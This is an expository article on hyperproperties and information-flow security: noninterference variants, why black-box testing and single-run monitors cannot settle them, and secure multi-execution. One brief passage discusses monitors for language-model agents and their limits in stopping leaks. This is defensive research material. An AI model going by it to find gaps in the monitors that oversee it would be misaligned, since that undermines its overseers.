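# Hyperproperties and the limits of black-box testing: checking information-flow requirements in software and AI models

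## Why one run cannot show an information leak

Under an information-flow requirement, one party's data must not influence what another party can observe. For example, bidders in a sealed auction should learn nothing about rival bids, and conference reviewers should learn nothing about the papers that other people are reviewing. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the best-known such requirement, noninterference, in 1982. In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named the wider class hyperproperties, because these requirements constrain a system's runs taken together. Some hyperproperties have nothing to do with secrecy. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, includes the robustness of controllers against disturbances and the minimum distance between the code words of an error-resistant code. Hyperproperties are awkward to test because most tests and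 monitors examine one run at a time, and a system can violate a hyperproperty even when every run looks correct by itself.

Suppose a program takes a secret salary and a public threshold, and prints "yes" if the salary is above the threshold and "no" otherwise. With a salary of 40,000 and a threshold of 50,000, it prints "no". This run alone doesn't show a leak, because a program that ignored the salary and always printed "no" would have produced the same record. With a salary of 60,000 and the same threshold, it prints "yes", which a program that always printed "yes" would also have done. But no program that ignores the salary could produce both records, because only the salary changed between the runs and so it must have changed the output.

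That last inference assumes the program is deterministic, meaning its inputs determine its output. A program that ignored the salary and chose its output at random could also have produced both records.

### Trace properties and hyperproperties

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, state the difference in terms of sets. A trace is the record of one run, written as a sequence of states. Their traces are all infinite; if a run halts, they repeat its final state forever. A system is the set $T$ of all the traces it can produce. A trace property is a set $P$ of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it when every one of its traces is acceptable:

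$$T \models P \iff T \subseteq P$$

Their example is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Writing $t[i]$ for the state at position $i$ of trace $t$, the rule is the set

$$\{\,t \mid \neg\exists\, i<j:\ \mathit{isFileRead}(t[i]) \wedge \mathit{isNetworkWrite}(t[j])\,\}$$

One run is enough to catch a violation. Once a write follows a read, the trace is outside the set of allowed traces, and nothing that happens later, in this run or any other, can change that. Access control works the same way, because each operation in a run is either within the requester's rights or not.

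A hyperproperty $H$ is a set of sets of traces. Each member of $H$ is the complete behaviour of one permitted system, and a system satisfies $H$ when its own set of traces is among them:

$$T \models H \iff T \in H$$

The subset test applies to each trace separately, while the membership test applies to the whole set, so whether a trace is acceptable can depend on which other traces the system has. For example, the "yes" run of the salary program is acceptable if the system answers "yes" to 50,000 whatever the salary is, but not if it can also answer "no" to the same threshold when the salary is lower. Every trace property $P$ has an equivalent hyperproperty, the collection of all subsets of $P$, so hyperproperties can express every requirement that trace properties can. They can also express requirements unrelated to secrets, such as Clarkson and Schneider's example of a mean response time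 below one second over all runs, where a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are quick.

Clarkson and Schneider report that none of the information-flow requirements they investigated are trace properties. They do not claim that this holds for all such requirements, because proving it would require a generally accepted definition of "information-flow policy", and there isn't one. The general claim is therefore less certain than textbooks suggest.

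A monitor that sees one run at a time can enforce secrecy, but it will also reject some harmless runs. The file-and-network rule is a crude example: a system that never writes to the network after reading the file cannot send the file's contents anywhere, but it also cannot send a fixed "finished" message, which would be harmless. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves a similar result for language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions. It concerns leaks that pass through an agent's decisions rather than through copied data. A monitor that sees only single runs can stop all such leaks, for instance by blocking every disclosure once the agent has read something it was not authorized to use, but no such monitor can do so without also rejecting some compliant runs. Label tracking, which attaches a secrecy label to data and to whatever the system computes from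 that data, has a similar tradeoff.

### Noninterference and its variants

Noninterference means that changing the secret input never changes the public output. For a deterministic program that computes a function $f$ of a secret input $s$ and a public input $p$, the condition is

$$\forall s, s', p:\quad f(s,p) = f(s',p)$$

Security papers usually write "high" for secret and "low" for public. Goguen and Meseguer's original definition concerned commands that users issue to a shared machine. Deleting all the commands of users with high clearance from any run must not change what the remaining users observe. In a deterministic machine, this is equivalent to requiring that any two runs with the same public commands look the same to those remaining users, because both runs must match the same purged run.

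Longer interactions need a notation that can compare two runs step by step. The usual one is HyperLTL, from *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014). It adds quantifiers over named runs to linear-time temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for describing how a single run unfolds. The prefix $\forall\pi$ means "for all runs $\pi$", and $\exists\pi$ means "there exists a run $\pi$". A subscript shows which run a fact belongs to, so $o_\pi$ means that output $o$ is on in run $\pi$ at the current step. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "at this step and every later one", and $\leftrightarrow$ means "has the same value as". An ordinary trace property needs only one "for all" at the front, as Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) note in *A temporal logic of security*, which introduced the first version of the logic. For example, access control becomes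 "for all runs, at every step, if a subject requests an operation, the system permits it exactly when the subject has the right".

Information flow needs at least two quantifiers. In the formulas below, which follow Finkbeiner, $h$ is the secret input, $l$ the public input and $o$ the public output. Observational determinism is the requirement that any two runs which start with the same public input give the same public output throughout:

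$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\ \big(l_\pi \leftrightarrow l_{\pi'}\big) \Longrightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\big(o_\pi \leftrightarrow o_{\pi'}\big)$$

For a deterministic program that receives its inputs at the start, this property is the same as noninterference. It is stricter than noninterference when a system makes random or free choices, because a publicly visible coin toss violates the property even if the toss is unrelated to the secret.

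Generalized noninterference tolerates the coin. It requires that every public observation be possible with every secret input:

$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\,\exists\pi''.\ \mathbf{G}\,\big((h_\pi \leftrightarrow h_{\pi''}) \wedge (l_{\pi'} \leftrightarrow l_{\pi''}) \wedge (o_{\pi'} \leftrightarrow o_{\pi''})\big)$$

For any two runs $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the system must also be capable of a run $\pi''$ that has the secret input of $\pi$ and the public input and output of $\pi'$. Because $\pi$ can be any run, an observer who has watched $\pi'$ cannot rule out any secret input.

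Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, show how the two requirements come apart in a model of a conference reviewing system. One reviewer is the observer. The papers assigned to her are public to her, with all their reviews and decisions, and everything about the other papers is secret. The authors then vary how the editor decides, and let a tool search every case with up to three reviewers and three papers:

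| How the editor decides on a paper | Noninterference | Generalized noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the most favourable of its reviews | holds | holds |
| Picks any one of its reviews | fails | holds |
| Picks any review of any paper in the system | fails | fails |

In the middle row, the tool found two runs in which the same paper had the same two reviews, one for acceptance and one for major revision, and the editor followed a different review each time. The editor's choice did not depend on any secret. The bottom row shows a real leak. If every review of the observer's paper recommends rejection and the editor accepts it anyway, the observer learns that somebody recommended accepting some other paper.

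### Why removing behaviour can create a leak

Generalized noninterference allows nondeterminism, but a system that satisfies it can have a more restricted version that leaks. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and they leave unspecified how it chooses. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies generalized noninterference. A version that always outputs the secret bit leaks it completely, even though each of its runs is also a possible run of the original system.

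Programmers routinely take this kind of step, called refinement, when they narrow a loose specification until a computer can execute it. Trace properties survive refinement because if every trace in a set is acceptable, so is every trace in any subset. Hyperproperties do not always survive it, because the programmer may remove a run that kept an observer uncertain about the secret. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* calls this the "refinement paradox" and reports A. W. Roscoe's objection that only sophistry could make a process secure when it is free to behave as though it were insecure. He blames the definition that approved the loose system. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers took a similar view in *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* (2003), adding observational determinism to noninterference to exclude attacks that exploit how a scheduler resolves free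 choices. Their condition rejects the loose system because two of its runs with the same public input can print 0 and 1. It also survives every refinement, because removing runs cannot create a conflicting pair.

A system that satisfies generalized noninterference can still leak information through the probabilities of its outputs. If the loose system picks among its three options with equal chance, it still satisfies the definition, but its output equals the secret bit two-thirds of the time, when it picks either the secret itself or the constant that matches it. Clarkson and colleagues say the same program might be acceptable if the choices make the output uniformly distributed, but that it is exploitable if an adversary can influence those choices. Probabilistic noninterference rules out this leak by requiring every public observation to have the same probability under every secret. Language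 models normally sample their output at random, so a guarantee for them needs a definition of this sort. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for language-model agents and uses a probabilistic version that must also allow for computations that never finish. It guarantees that only inputs at or below a given secrecy level can influence a result labelled with that level.

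### How many runs a violation takes

A safety property for single runs forbids some "bad thing" that happens in finite time and that no later event can undo. Clarkson and Schneider extend this by letting the bad thing be a finite set of finite traces. A requirement is $k$-safety if $k$ traces are always enough to show a violation. The file-and-network rule is 1-safety. Observational determinism is 2-safety, and its bad thing is a pair of traces like the "yes" and "no" runs of the salary program. Robust declassification, the requirement that an attacker cannot control what a program deliberately releases, takes a comparison of four traces, according to a table in notes from the University of Oregon.

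The number of runs needed to show a violation can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a system splits a secret into $k$ shares, all of which are necessary to reconstruct it, and each run may output one share. The requirement that the system never outputs all $k$ shares across its runs is a $k$-safety property, and fewer than $k$ runs cannot show a violation. $k$-safety is convenient for deductive proofs because an analyst can treat $k$ copies of the program as one larger program and check an ordinary safety property of it. This technique is called self-composition.

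Limits on the quantity of leaked information also have this form. Few useful programs satisfy noninterference outright. As *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) observes, a password checker violates it simply by saying whether the guess was right. One remedy is declassification, a stated exception: Clarkson and colleagues write a version of observational determinism that compares only runs in which the password check came out the same way. Another is to bound the leak. A common measure is an adversary's best chance of guessing the secret in one try,

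$$V(X) = \max_x \mathbb{P}[X = x]$$

The chance of guessing a four-digit PIN drawn uniformly at random in one try is 1 in 10,000, and after one rejected guess it is 1 in 9,999. If a program is deterministic and the secret is uniformly distributed, the program leaks at most $n$ bits if and only if no $2^n+1$ runs with the same public input all have different public outputs. A password checker has two possible answers to a given guess, so it leaks at most one bit. To show that another program leaks more than one bit, a tester needs three runs with the same public input and three different answers.

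Generalized noninterference is not $k$-safety for any $k$. A system violates it when a required run is absent, and no finite collection of observed runs can establish that absence. Clarkson and Schneider derive this from refinement. If a system satisfies the requirement, removing the run $\pi''$ that mixes the other two leaves a system that violates it. But someone who has seen only the remaining runs cannot rule out that $\pi''$ will appear later. For the same reason, a monitor that knows nothing about the system cannot check most requirements of the form "for every run there exists another".

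Noninterference is 2-safety provided that the system is deterministic. If a tester runs a system twice with the same public input but different secrets and sees different outputs, she has proved a leak only if she knows the system is deterministic. Otherwise, further runs might show that both outputs occur with both secrets.

The number of runs needed to show a leak also depends on what the observer can see, which must be specified in an observation model. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a loop that only counts a secret number down to zero. It produces the same public values for every secret but takes longer for larger ones, so it satisfies observational determinism if the observer sees only values, and leaks if the observer also has a clock. Whether a program halts can also reveal information. If it halts for one secret and runs forever for another, an observer who could wait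 forever could tell the two secrets apart. But no finite pair of records proves this leak, because the run that has not halted yet might still halt with the same output. Many definitions exclude this channel for that reason and are called "termination-insensitive".

### Three kinds of access

Checkers are usually called black-box, gray-box or white-box, depending on how much they know about the system. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) defines these terms for monitors, which are programs that watch runs and answer "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". A black-box monitor has no information about the system beyond the runs it has watched, so it has to treat every conceivable behaviour as possible. A gray-box monitor also has an approximate description of the runs the system can produce, and a white-box monitor has the exact set. The paper's opening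 example is a policy under which every pair of runs must agree on when some event $a$ occurs. In one run $a$ occurs at steps 1 and 4, and in another at steps 1, 2 and 5. A black-box monitor can conclude from this pair that the policy is violated, but it could not conclude from any number of agreeing runs that the policy holds, because the next run might differ.

Clarkson and Schneider use "black box" differently. In their account, the observer of a black-box system sees each new state as the system produces it and may reset the system at any time, whereas a tester of a web service can do neither. "More access" can mean at least three different things, and the salary program shows what each is useful for.

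Replay means running the same request again with only the secret input changed. It exposed the salary leak in two runs, and the tester did not need to look inside the program. If the program makes random choices, one pair of runs is not enough, and the tester has to compare how often each output occurs for each secret.

A record of a program's internal state during one run can show that a secret entered a computation, but not what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Suppose a debugger shows that the program read the salary, compared it with 50,000 and printed "no". A program that made the same comparison but printed "no" on either result would leave an identical record.

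The source code of a small deterministic program is an exact model of its possible runs. An analyst who reads both branches can work out that a salary of 60,000 would print "yes", without running the program with that value. Models of large systems are approximate and may include runs that the real system cannot produce, so some conclusions have to remain "unknown".

These kinds of access often come together, but not always. Someone who has the code can usually run it and attach a debugger, but a customer with a service's published source code may be unable to inspect the running copy. An operator may keep detailed internal logs of live traffic and still have no way to repeat a customer's request with different data.

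Control over the secret varies most between settings. Someone testing a program on her own machine can set both the secret and public inputs, and can restore the starting state and fix the random seed between runs. On a shared service, the secret is usually someone else's data. In the web auction that Stucki and colleagues use as an example, bids arrive remotely from parties who need not know each other's bids. A tester logged in as one bidder can change her own bid but not a rival's, which is the input whose influence she wants to measure. Waiting for the rival to change his bid is a poor substitute, because she does not know when he has done so or what else changed in the meantime. She can open two accounts and bid from both, which lets her repeat the auction with a different secret bid that she enters herself. The result then applies to other customers only to the extent that the service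 handles their data the way it handled hers.

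## What can be proved about testing from inputs and outputs alone

The tester with two auction accounts can change a secret bid and compare the public outputs. If the system is deterministic, she can prove a leak this way but usually cannot rule one out. If the requirement is that every run have some matching run, she often can neither prove a leak nor rule one out.

### Deterministic programs

Suppose a deterministic program computes $f(s,p)$ from a secret input $s$ and a public input $p$, and the tester can choose both inputs and start every run from the same state. As with the salary program, she proves a leak if she finds two secrets $s$ and $s'$ and a public input $p$ with $f(s,p)\neq f(s',p)$. If the program leaks, such a pair exists, and black-box testing can find it, because a tester who works through all the inputs in order will eventually reach it as long as every run halts.

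Proving that there is no leak takes many more runs, although she doesn't have to compare every secret with every other. She can pick one reference secret $s_0$ and check that

$$f(s,p)=f(s_0,p)$$

for every $s$ and $p$, because two outputs that both equal $f(s_0,p)$ also equal each other. A program with an 8-bit secret and an 8-bit public input has 65,536 input combinations, and running all of them settles the question.

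But she cannot skip any combination. If she leaves out $(s^*,p^*)$, some other program gives the same outputs on every combination she ran, but its output on $(s^*,p^*)$ differs from its output on another secret with the same $p^*$. That program leaks and would have passed the same tests.

If the inputs can be texts of any length, no finite set of tests covers them all, so testing cannot confirm noninterference. The same is true of simpler requirements, such as the rule that a program never print a negative number. The only difference is that one run can refute that rule, while refuting noninterference takes two.

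### A leak behind one public value

Even on a finite domain, exhaustive testing can be out of reach. In this program, $K$ is a fixed 64-bit number that the programmer chose and the tester doesn't know:

```
if p == K:  print(s)
else:       print(0)
```

The program prints the secret in full, but only in response to one public value. Let one test be a pair of runs with the same public input and two different secrets. At a billion tests a second, trying every public value takes

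$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^{9}\ \text{per second}}\approx 1.84\times10^{10}\ \text{seconds}\approx 585\ \text{years}$$

On average the tester would reach $K$ about halfway through the search, after 292 years. A million machines in parallel would finish the whole search in about five hours, but if the programmer used a 128-bit $K$ instead, the same machines would need about $10^{16}$ years. Choosing public values at random is no better, because a trillion random tests have about a 1 in 18 million chance of including the 64-bit $K$.

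Testers who cannot try everything often report that they saw no failure in $n$ tests. If each test is an independent draw from the same distribution and fails with probability $q$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

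After 3,000 tests without a failure, for example, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

The rate $q$ applies only to the distribution she drew the tests from. If she picks public values uniformly, the program above fails each test with probability about $5\times10^{-20}$, so the bound is correct. But an attacker who knows $K$ will send it and get the secret every time. The bound is more useful when nobody is choosing inputs to cause a leak and the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in use.

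The choice of secrets matters too. The salary program from the previous section prints "no" for every salary below the threshold. A tester who sets the threshold to 50,000 and samples salaries between 30,000 and 45,000 will never see two different outputs.

### Requirements that neither runs nor failures can settle

For some requirements, a tester cannot even prove a violation. Stucki and colleagues show this by modifying their policy that all runs must agree on when an event $a$ occurs. The modified policy requires each run to agree with at least one other run. Two disagreeing runs prove a violation of the original policy but not of the modified one, because each might agree with a run that the tester hasn't seen yet.

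In this result, a requirement is monitorable if every observation can grow into one that permanently satisfies or permanently violates it. An observation is a finite set of finite traces, which represents everything the monitor has recorded so far. It grows when a recorded run continues or a new run begins. It permanently satisfies a requirement if every complete set of runs that extends it meets the requirement, and permanently violates the requirement if none does.

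This definition requires only that a verdict always remain possible; the monitor need never reach one. Some requirements on single runs do not meet even this definition. For example, no finite record can settle whether $a$ occurs infinitely often, because $a$ might stop occurring or start again after the record ends.

The theorem of Stucki and colleagues concerns requirements of the form

$$\forall\pi.\,\exists\pi'.\ \mathbf{G}\,F$$

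Here $F$ compares two runs at a single step, using only their valuations, meaning which facts are true in each run at that step. $F$ is reflexive if $F(v,v)$ is true for every valuation $v$, so every run can serve as its own match. $F$ is serial if every valuation $v$ has some $v'$ for which $F(v,v')$ is true. The theorem is that the requirement is non-monitorable exactly when $F$ is serial and not reflexive.

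For example, let $F$ mean that $a$ is on in one run and off in the other. The relation $F$ is serial because every valuation has an opposite, and it is not reflexive because no valuation is its own opposite. A monitor can therefore never determine whether every run of a system has an opposite run.

To prove the theorem, suppose that $F$ is serial and not reflexive, and take any observation $U$. If $U$ is empty, add an arbitrary run to it. The proof shows that $U$ is consistent both with a system that meets the requirement and with one that violates it.

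The set of all conceivable traces extends $U$ and meets the requirement. Given any trace $\pi$, we can build a matching trace $\pi'$ one step at a time. At each step, seriality guarantees a valuation that makes $F$ true alongside the valuation of $\pi$. The trace $\pi'$ belongs to the set because the set contains every trace.

Another extension of $U$ breaks the requirement. Since $F$ is not reflexive, $F(v,v)$ is false for some valuation $v$. We can extend the recorded runs to the same length, give them all the valuation $v$ at the next step, and continue them in any way. At that step, $F$ is false for every pair of runs, so no run has a match.

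Since $U$ could be any observation, the same is true of every observation that extends it. No observation permanently satisfies or violates the requirement, so the requirement is non-monitorable.

For the other direction, if $F$ is reflexive, every run matches itself, so the requirement holds for every system and a monitor can answer "satisfied" immediately. If $F$ is not serial, some valuation $v$ makes $F$ false whatever the other run does. Any observation can be extended to include a run that reaches $v$, which permanently violates the requirement. In both cases the requirement is monitorable.

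The monitorable cases are not very interesting. A reflexive $F$ excludes nothing, and when $F$ is not serial, one run can break the requirement by itself, so the requirement doesn't really depend on comparing runs. Some requirements, like the modified policy about $a$, do not let a run match itself.

The theorem applies directly to a secrecy requirement called non-inference, which McLean proposed. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic*, give a variant that is equivalent to

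$$\forall\pi.\,\exists\pi'.\ \mathbf{G}\,\big((l_\pi\leftrightarrow l_{\pi'})\wedge(o_\pi\leftrightarrow o_{\pi'})\wedge\neg h_{\pi'}\big)$$

Non-inference requires that, for every run, some run looks the same to the public observer and has the secret input $h$ always off. The comparison is serial, because every valuation matches a copy of itself with $h$ switched off. It is not reflexive, because a valuation with $h$ on does not match itself. So a black-box monitor can neither confirm nor refute non-inference.

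### Generalized noninterference

Generalized noninterference compares three runs, so the theorem does not apply directly, but the same obstacle appears. Suppose a system takes one secret bit and prints one public bit, with no other input. A tester runs it with secret 0 and sees 0, then with secret 1 and sees 1. Generalized noninterference requires both outputs to be possible with both secrets, so the system must also be able to print 1 with secret 0 and 0 with secret 1.

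A program that prints the secret would produce only the two pairs the tester saw. A program that tosses a coin could also have produced them, but would eventually produce the missing pairs too. Unless she knows that the system is deterministic, she cannot tell whether it satisfies generalized noninterference, and further runs that repeat the same two pairs do not help.

Repeated runs do provide evidence about probabilities. A fair coin matches the secret in 20 consecutive runs about once in a million attempts, so 20 matches are strong evidence against probabilistic noninterference. The number of runs needed depends on how small an influence the tester wants to detect. The 20 matches do not refute generalized noninterference, which a system satisfies even if it prints a bit that differs from the secret only once in $10^{15}$ runs.

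In this small example, testing can confirm generalized noninterference but cannot refute it, which is the reverse of the usual situation. If the tester knows that each run consists of one secret bit and one output bit, then seeing all four pairs confirms the property permanently, because no other kind of run is possible. No observation can refute it, because any missing pair might still appear.

She can no longer confirm the requirement either if the system keeps running, taking a new secret bit and printing a new output bit at every step. Whatever she has seen so far is consistent with a system that can produce every conceivable run, and that system meets the requirement. Her observations are also consistent with a system whose output at the next step equals the secret in every run, with both values occurring. That system fails the requirement because no run combines secret 1 with output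 0 at that step. Generalized noninterference is therefore non-monitorable for such systems.

Clarkson and Schneider prove part of this for a wider class of "possibilistic" requirements, which typically demand that every public observation be compatible with a large set of secret behaviours. Each requirement in the class corresponds to an operation that takes a set of runs and adds those needed to meet the requirement. Applying the operation to any finite observation produces a system that meets the requirement, so no finite observation can show that a system violates it. The result covers all possibilistic information-flow policies if, as Heiko Mantel argues, they all have this form.

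These results all concern certain, permanent verdicts from a monitor that must allow for every conceivable run. A model of the system that rules out some of those runs can make such a verdict possible.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

A monitor can also intervene to prevent a violation. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching the steps of one run and stopping the program when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls, operating-system kernels and most other enforcement mechanisms of the time worked this way.

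Schneider argues that such a monitor observes only the current run, so it must accept or reject each run by itself and can enforce only trace properties. It also can't predict what the program will do next. If it let an unacceptable partial run continue because later steps could make it acceptable, the program might stop before taking them. So once a partial run is unacceptable, every continuation of it must be unacceptable too. Finally, the monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

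Together these conditions define the safety properties of the previous section, which include access control. The requirement that a user eventually get access to a resource is not a safety property, because the user might still get access later. Adding a maximum waiting time makes it a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop the program cannot make a late response arrive on time. Such a monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

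Information flow is not a trace property, so a monitor of this kind can only enforce a stricter policy instead, such as the file-and-network rule. At the extreme, a monitor can prevent every leak by never letting the program run. According to Basin et al. (2012), Ligatti and others later analysed more powerful monitors that can also insert and suppress actions.

Schneider excluded mechanisms that have information about a program's alternative runs or modify the program before running it. He wrote that information about alternative runs gives a mechanism more power, but left open how much.

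### Secure multi-execution

Secure multi-execution enforces noninterference on any program, without analysing its code, by running one copy of the program for each secrecy level (Devriese and Piessens, 2010, *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*). With two levels, the public copy receives the real public input and a fixed default value in place of the secret, while the secret copy receives both real inputs. The system keeps only the public copy's public output and the secret copy's secret output.

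For a program that receives all its inputs at the start, the reason this works fits in two lines. Write $f_L(s,p)$ for the public output, $f_H(s,p)$ for the secret output and $d$ for the default value. Under secure multi-execution, the outputs are

$$\text{public: } f_L(d,p)\qquad\qquad \text{secret: } f_H(s,p)$$

The public output cannot depend on $s$, because the copy that computes it never receives $s$. If the original program satisfied noninterference, then $f_L(d,p)=f_L(s,p)$, so the public output is unchanged.

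If someone sends $K$ to the program with the 64-bit trigger, the public copy prints the default value instead of the secret. This works even if nobody has found $K$ or knows that the program has a trigger.

Devriese and Piessens prove both results for a small deterministic language in which programs can read and write repeatedly. Every program run under their method satisfies noninterference, even if the observer can measure time or notice that the program never halts. This proof assumes a scheduler that always runs the copy with the lowest secrecy level first, so public output never waits for a secret computation. They also prove that if the original program satisfies noninterference, including for leaks through failure to halt, their method preserves the inputs and outputs on each channel in every run that halts. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld (2013) point out in *Secure Multi-Execution* that the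 order of messages on different channels can still change.

This is consistent with Schneider's result, which concerns mechanisms that judge a single run. Secure multi-execution runs the program again with a changed secret and uses the second run to replace part of the program's behaviour. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) reports that every known method claimed to enforce information-flow control without false alarms is based on running multiple copies of the program.

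### What secure multi-execution costs

Devriese and Piessens measured the extra time and memory needed to run one copy of a program for each of two secrecy levels, using Mozilla's JavaScript engine and a Google benchmark suite on a dual-core computer. Running the copies one after the other generally took at least twice as long as running the original program but used little extra memory. Running them in parallel took 2% to 25% longer and used 50% to 100% more memory. One extra benchmark, which they wrote to spend much of its time waiting for input and output, ran faster in parallel than the original program because the two copies could wait at the same time.

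These figures depend on having a spare processor core for the second copy. The number of copies grows with the number of secrecy levels, so a service that treated each of its thousand customers as a separate level, to keep their data secret from one another, would need at least a thousand copies.

The method is black-box because nobody has to read the program, but it requires more control than ordinary testing. The operator has to intercept every input and output, assign each one a secrecy level, and keep the copies from communicating with each other. Some inputs also have effects outside the program. For example, if a script displays the prompt "Are you sure?", two copies would normally display it twice. Devriese and Piessens avoid this by having the copy at the prompt's own level display it, while copies at higher levels wait and reuse the answer. A browser maker can impose these rules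 on the scripts in a web page, but a customer of a remote service can't impose them on the service.

The operator must also choose default values that the program can handle. In Devriese and Piessens's example, a webmail script searches a message's text for "abc" and sends the text and the search result to an outside server. In the public copy, they replace the text with JavaScript's `undefined`. This removes the leak, but in ordinary JavaScript, searching an undefined value causes an error. An empty string would let the script continue. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld list crashes from badly chosen defaults among the method's drawbacks.

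The scheduler is another weak point. Running the public copy first works for a program that runs once from start to finish, but a web page must also respond to later events, such as clicks, which the public copy can't handle before they happen. FlowFox, a version of the Firefox browser that uses secure multi-execution, therefore runs the public copy first for each event separately. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that this allows a timing leak. A script can schedule a public task that runs after the secret copy's main work and measures how long that work took. Even for a single program, if the public copy loops forever, the secret copy never runs.

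Random choices need separate treatment. Devriese and Piessens see no fundamental obstacle to handling them, because the public copy still cannot access the secret, but they leave the formal proof to later work. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld suggest treating a source of randomness as another input with its own secrecy level and passing its values to the appropriate copies.

### Enforcing a requirement without learning whether the program met it

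Secure multi-execution guarantees that the combined system satisfies noninterference, whether the original program was safe or leaked everything. This helps people who have to run code they cannot review. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld mention that Barack Obama's campaign website contained 76 third-party tracking scripts at the time of the 2012 election. But although the method blocks scripts from stealing data, it doesn't tell a site owner which ones were doing so.

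The method can also remove behaviour that users want. If the salary program runs with a default salary of 0, it will answer "no" to a threshold of 50,000 for everyone, including a person who earns 60,000. The original program violated noninterference, but its purpose was to tell the public whether the salary exceeded the threshold. To keep that function, the operator has to add a declassification rule that releases the answer. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld extend the method with such rules, which pass selected values from the secret copy to the public one.

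Rafnsson and Sabelfeld also add a way to detect leaks. The secret copy has the real inputs, so it computes the public output that the original program would have produced. Before discarding that output, the system can compare it with the public copy's output. To make the comparison reliable, they synchronize the copies so that a secure program keeps its original order of messages. If the two outputs differ, the original program violated noninterference.

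This comparison is a black-box test whose two secrets are the real value and the default value, so it has the same limits as other tests. With a default salary of 0, a real salary of 40,000 and a threshold of 50,000, both copies of the salary program print "no", so the system reports no difference even though the program leaks. The trigger program also passes every comparison until someone sends $K$.

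TightLip, an earlier Linux system that Devriese and Piessens discuss, made a similar comparison. When a process opened a confidential file, TightLip started a second process with a version of the file without the confidential data, and compared the two processes' system calls. It let the original process continue as long as the calls were identical. After the first difference, it could no longer compare the processes meaningfully, so it had to treat all later output as sensitive. Secure multi-execution avoids this problem because its public output always comes from the copy without the secret. Adding leak detection can still create a new leak if the public observer sees the alarms, because whether an alarm goes off can depend on the secret.

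## How a model of the system makes more requirements checkable

In the previous section, a tester saw the one-bit system print 0 for secret 0 and 1 for secret 1. Those two runs did not settle whether the system satisfies generalized noninterference. If she learns that the system is deterministic, she knows that it fails, because it will never print 1 for secret 0. She needs only this fact about which runs are possible, not a third run or a view of the program's memory.

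Knowing how many runs there will be can also help. A black-box monitor can never report a violation of the requirement that each run agree with at least one other run on when an event $a$ occurs. But if the monitor knows the system will run only three times, it can report a violation as soon as one run disagrees with both of the others.

### Verdicts about one system

Stucki and colleagues build this idea into the definition of a verdict. Write $O$ for the monitor's observation and $B$ for a complete behaviour of a system, meaning the whole set of runs it makes. A black-box monitor can report a violation of a requirement $\varphi$ only if every conceivable $B$ that extends $O$ breaks $\varphi$. A gray-box monitor has a collection $\mathcal{S}$ of the behaviours that this particular system can have, and it needs only

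$$\text{for all } B\in\mathcal{S} \text{ that extend } O:\quad B\not\models\varphi$$

The verdict "satisfied" works the same way, with $B\models\varphi$. For the deterministic one-bit system, $\mathcal{S}$ contains only behaviours in which each secret has a single output. This excludes the behaviour with all four combinations of secret and output, which a black-box monitor could not rule out.

Stucki and colleagues define a monitor as a computable function from observations to "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown", because a correct verdict is of little use if no program can compute it. A monitor is sound if every definite verdict it returns is permanently correct, and perfect if it also returns a definite verdict whenever a permanently correct one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that always returns "unknown" is never wrong. Even a perfect monitor can be uninformative.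 In a 2019 talk, Stucki and colleagues noted that every LTL requirement has a perfect monitor, but the one for the requirement that $a$ occur infinitely often always returns "unknown".

Strong monitorability excludes such cases. A requirement is strongly monitorable for a system if there is a sound monitor such that every observation can be extended to one on which the monitor gives a definite answer. The definition in the previous section, which Stucki and colleagues call semantic monitorability, requires only that a definite answer would be correct, even if no program could find it.

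Termination shows the difference. A deterministic program with a fixed input has only one run, which either halts or doesn't, so one of the two answers is correct before the run begins. For each such program, there is therefore a monitor that simply prints the right answer, but no algorithm can work out what that answer is for every program.

### A requirement to collect no more data than necessary

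The main example of Stucki and colleagues comes from privacy law. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets out the principle of data minimization, which for software means collecting only data that the program uses. Suppose a program computes $f$ from several inputs, each from a different source. The program is distributed data-minimal if, for every input position $k$ and every two distinct values $x$ and $y$ at that position, some setting $z$ of the other inputs makes the outputs differ:

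$$\forall k,\ \forall x\neq y,\ \exists z:\quad f(z[k\mapsto x])\neq f(z[k\mapsto y])$$

Here $z[k\mapsto x]$ means the inputs $z$ with $x$ in position $k$. If no such $z$ exists, the program never needs to distinguish $x$ from $y$, so the source could have sent the same value for both.

An auction program that outputs the highest bid meets this requirement. Bids of 30 and 40 from one bidder lead to different outputs if nobody else bids more than 30. If somebody else bids 100, the difference between 30 and 40 doesn't affect the output, but the bidder cannot know that when she submits her bid. A stricter version, monolithic data minimality, assumes that one party sees all the inputs and can reduce them together. It requires any two different combinations of inputs to give different outputs, and the auction program fails it.

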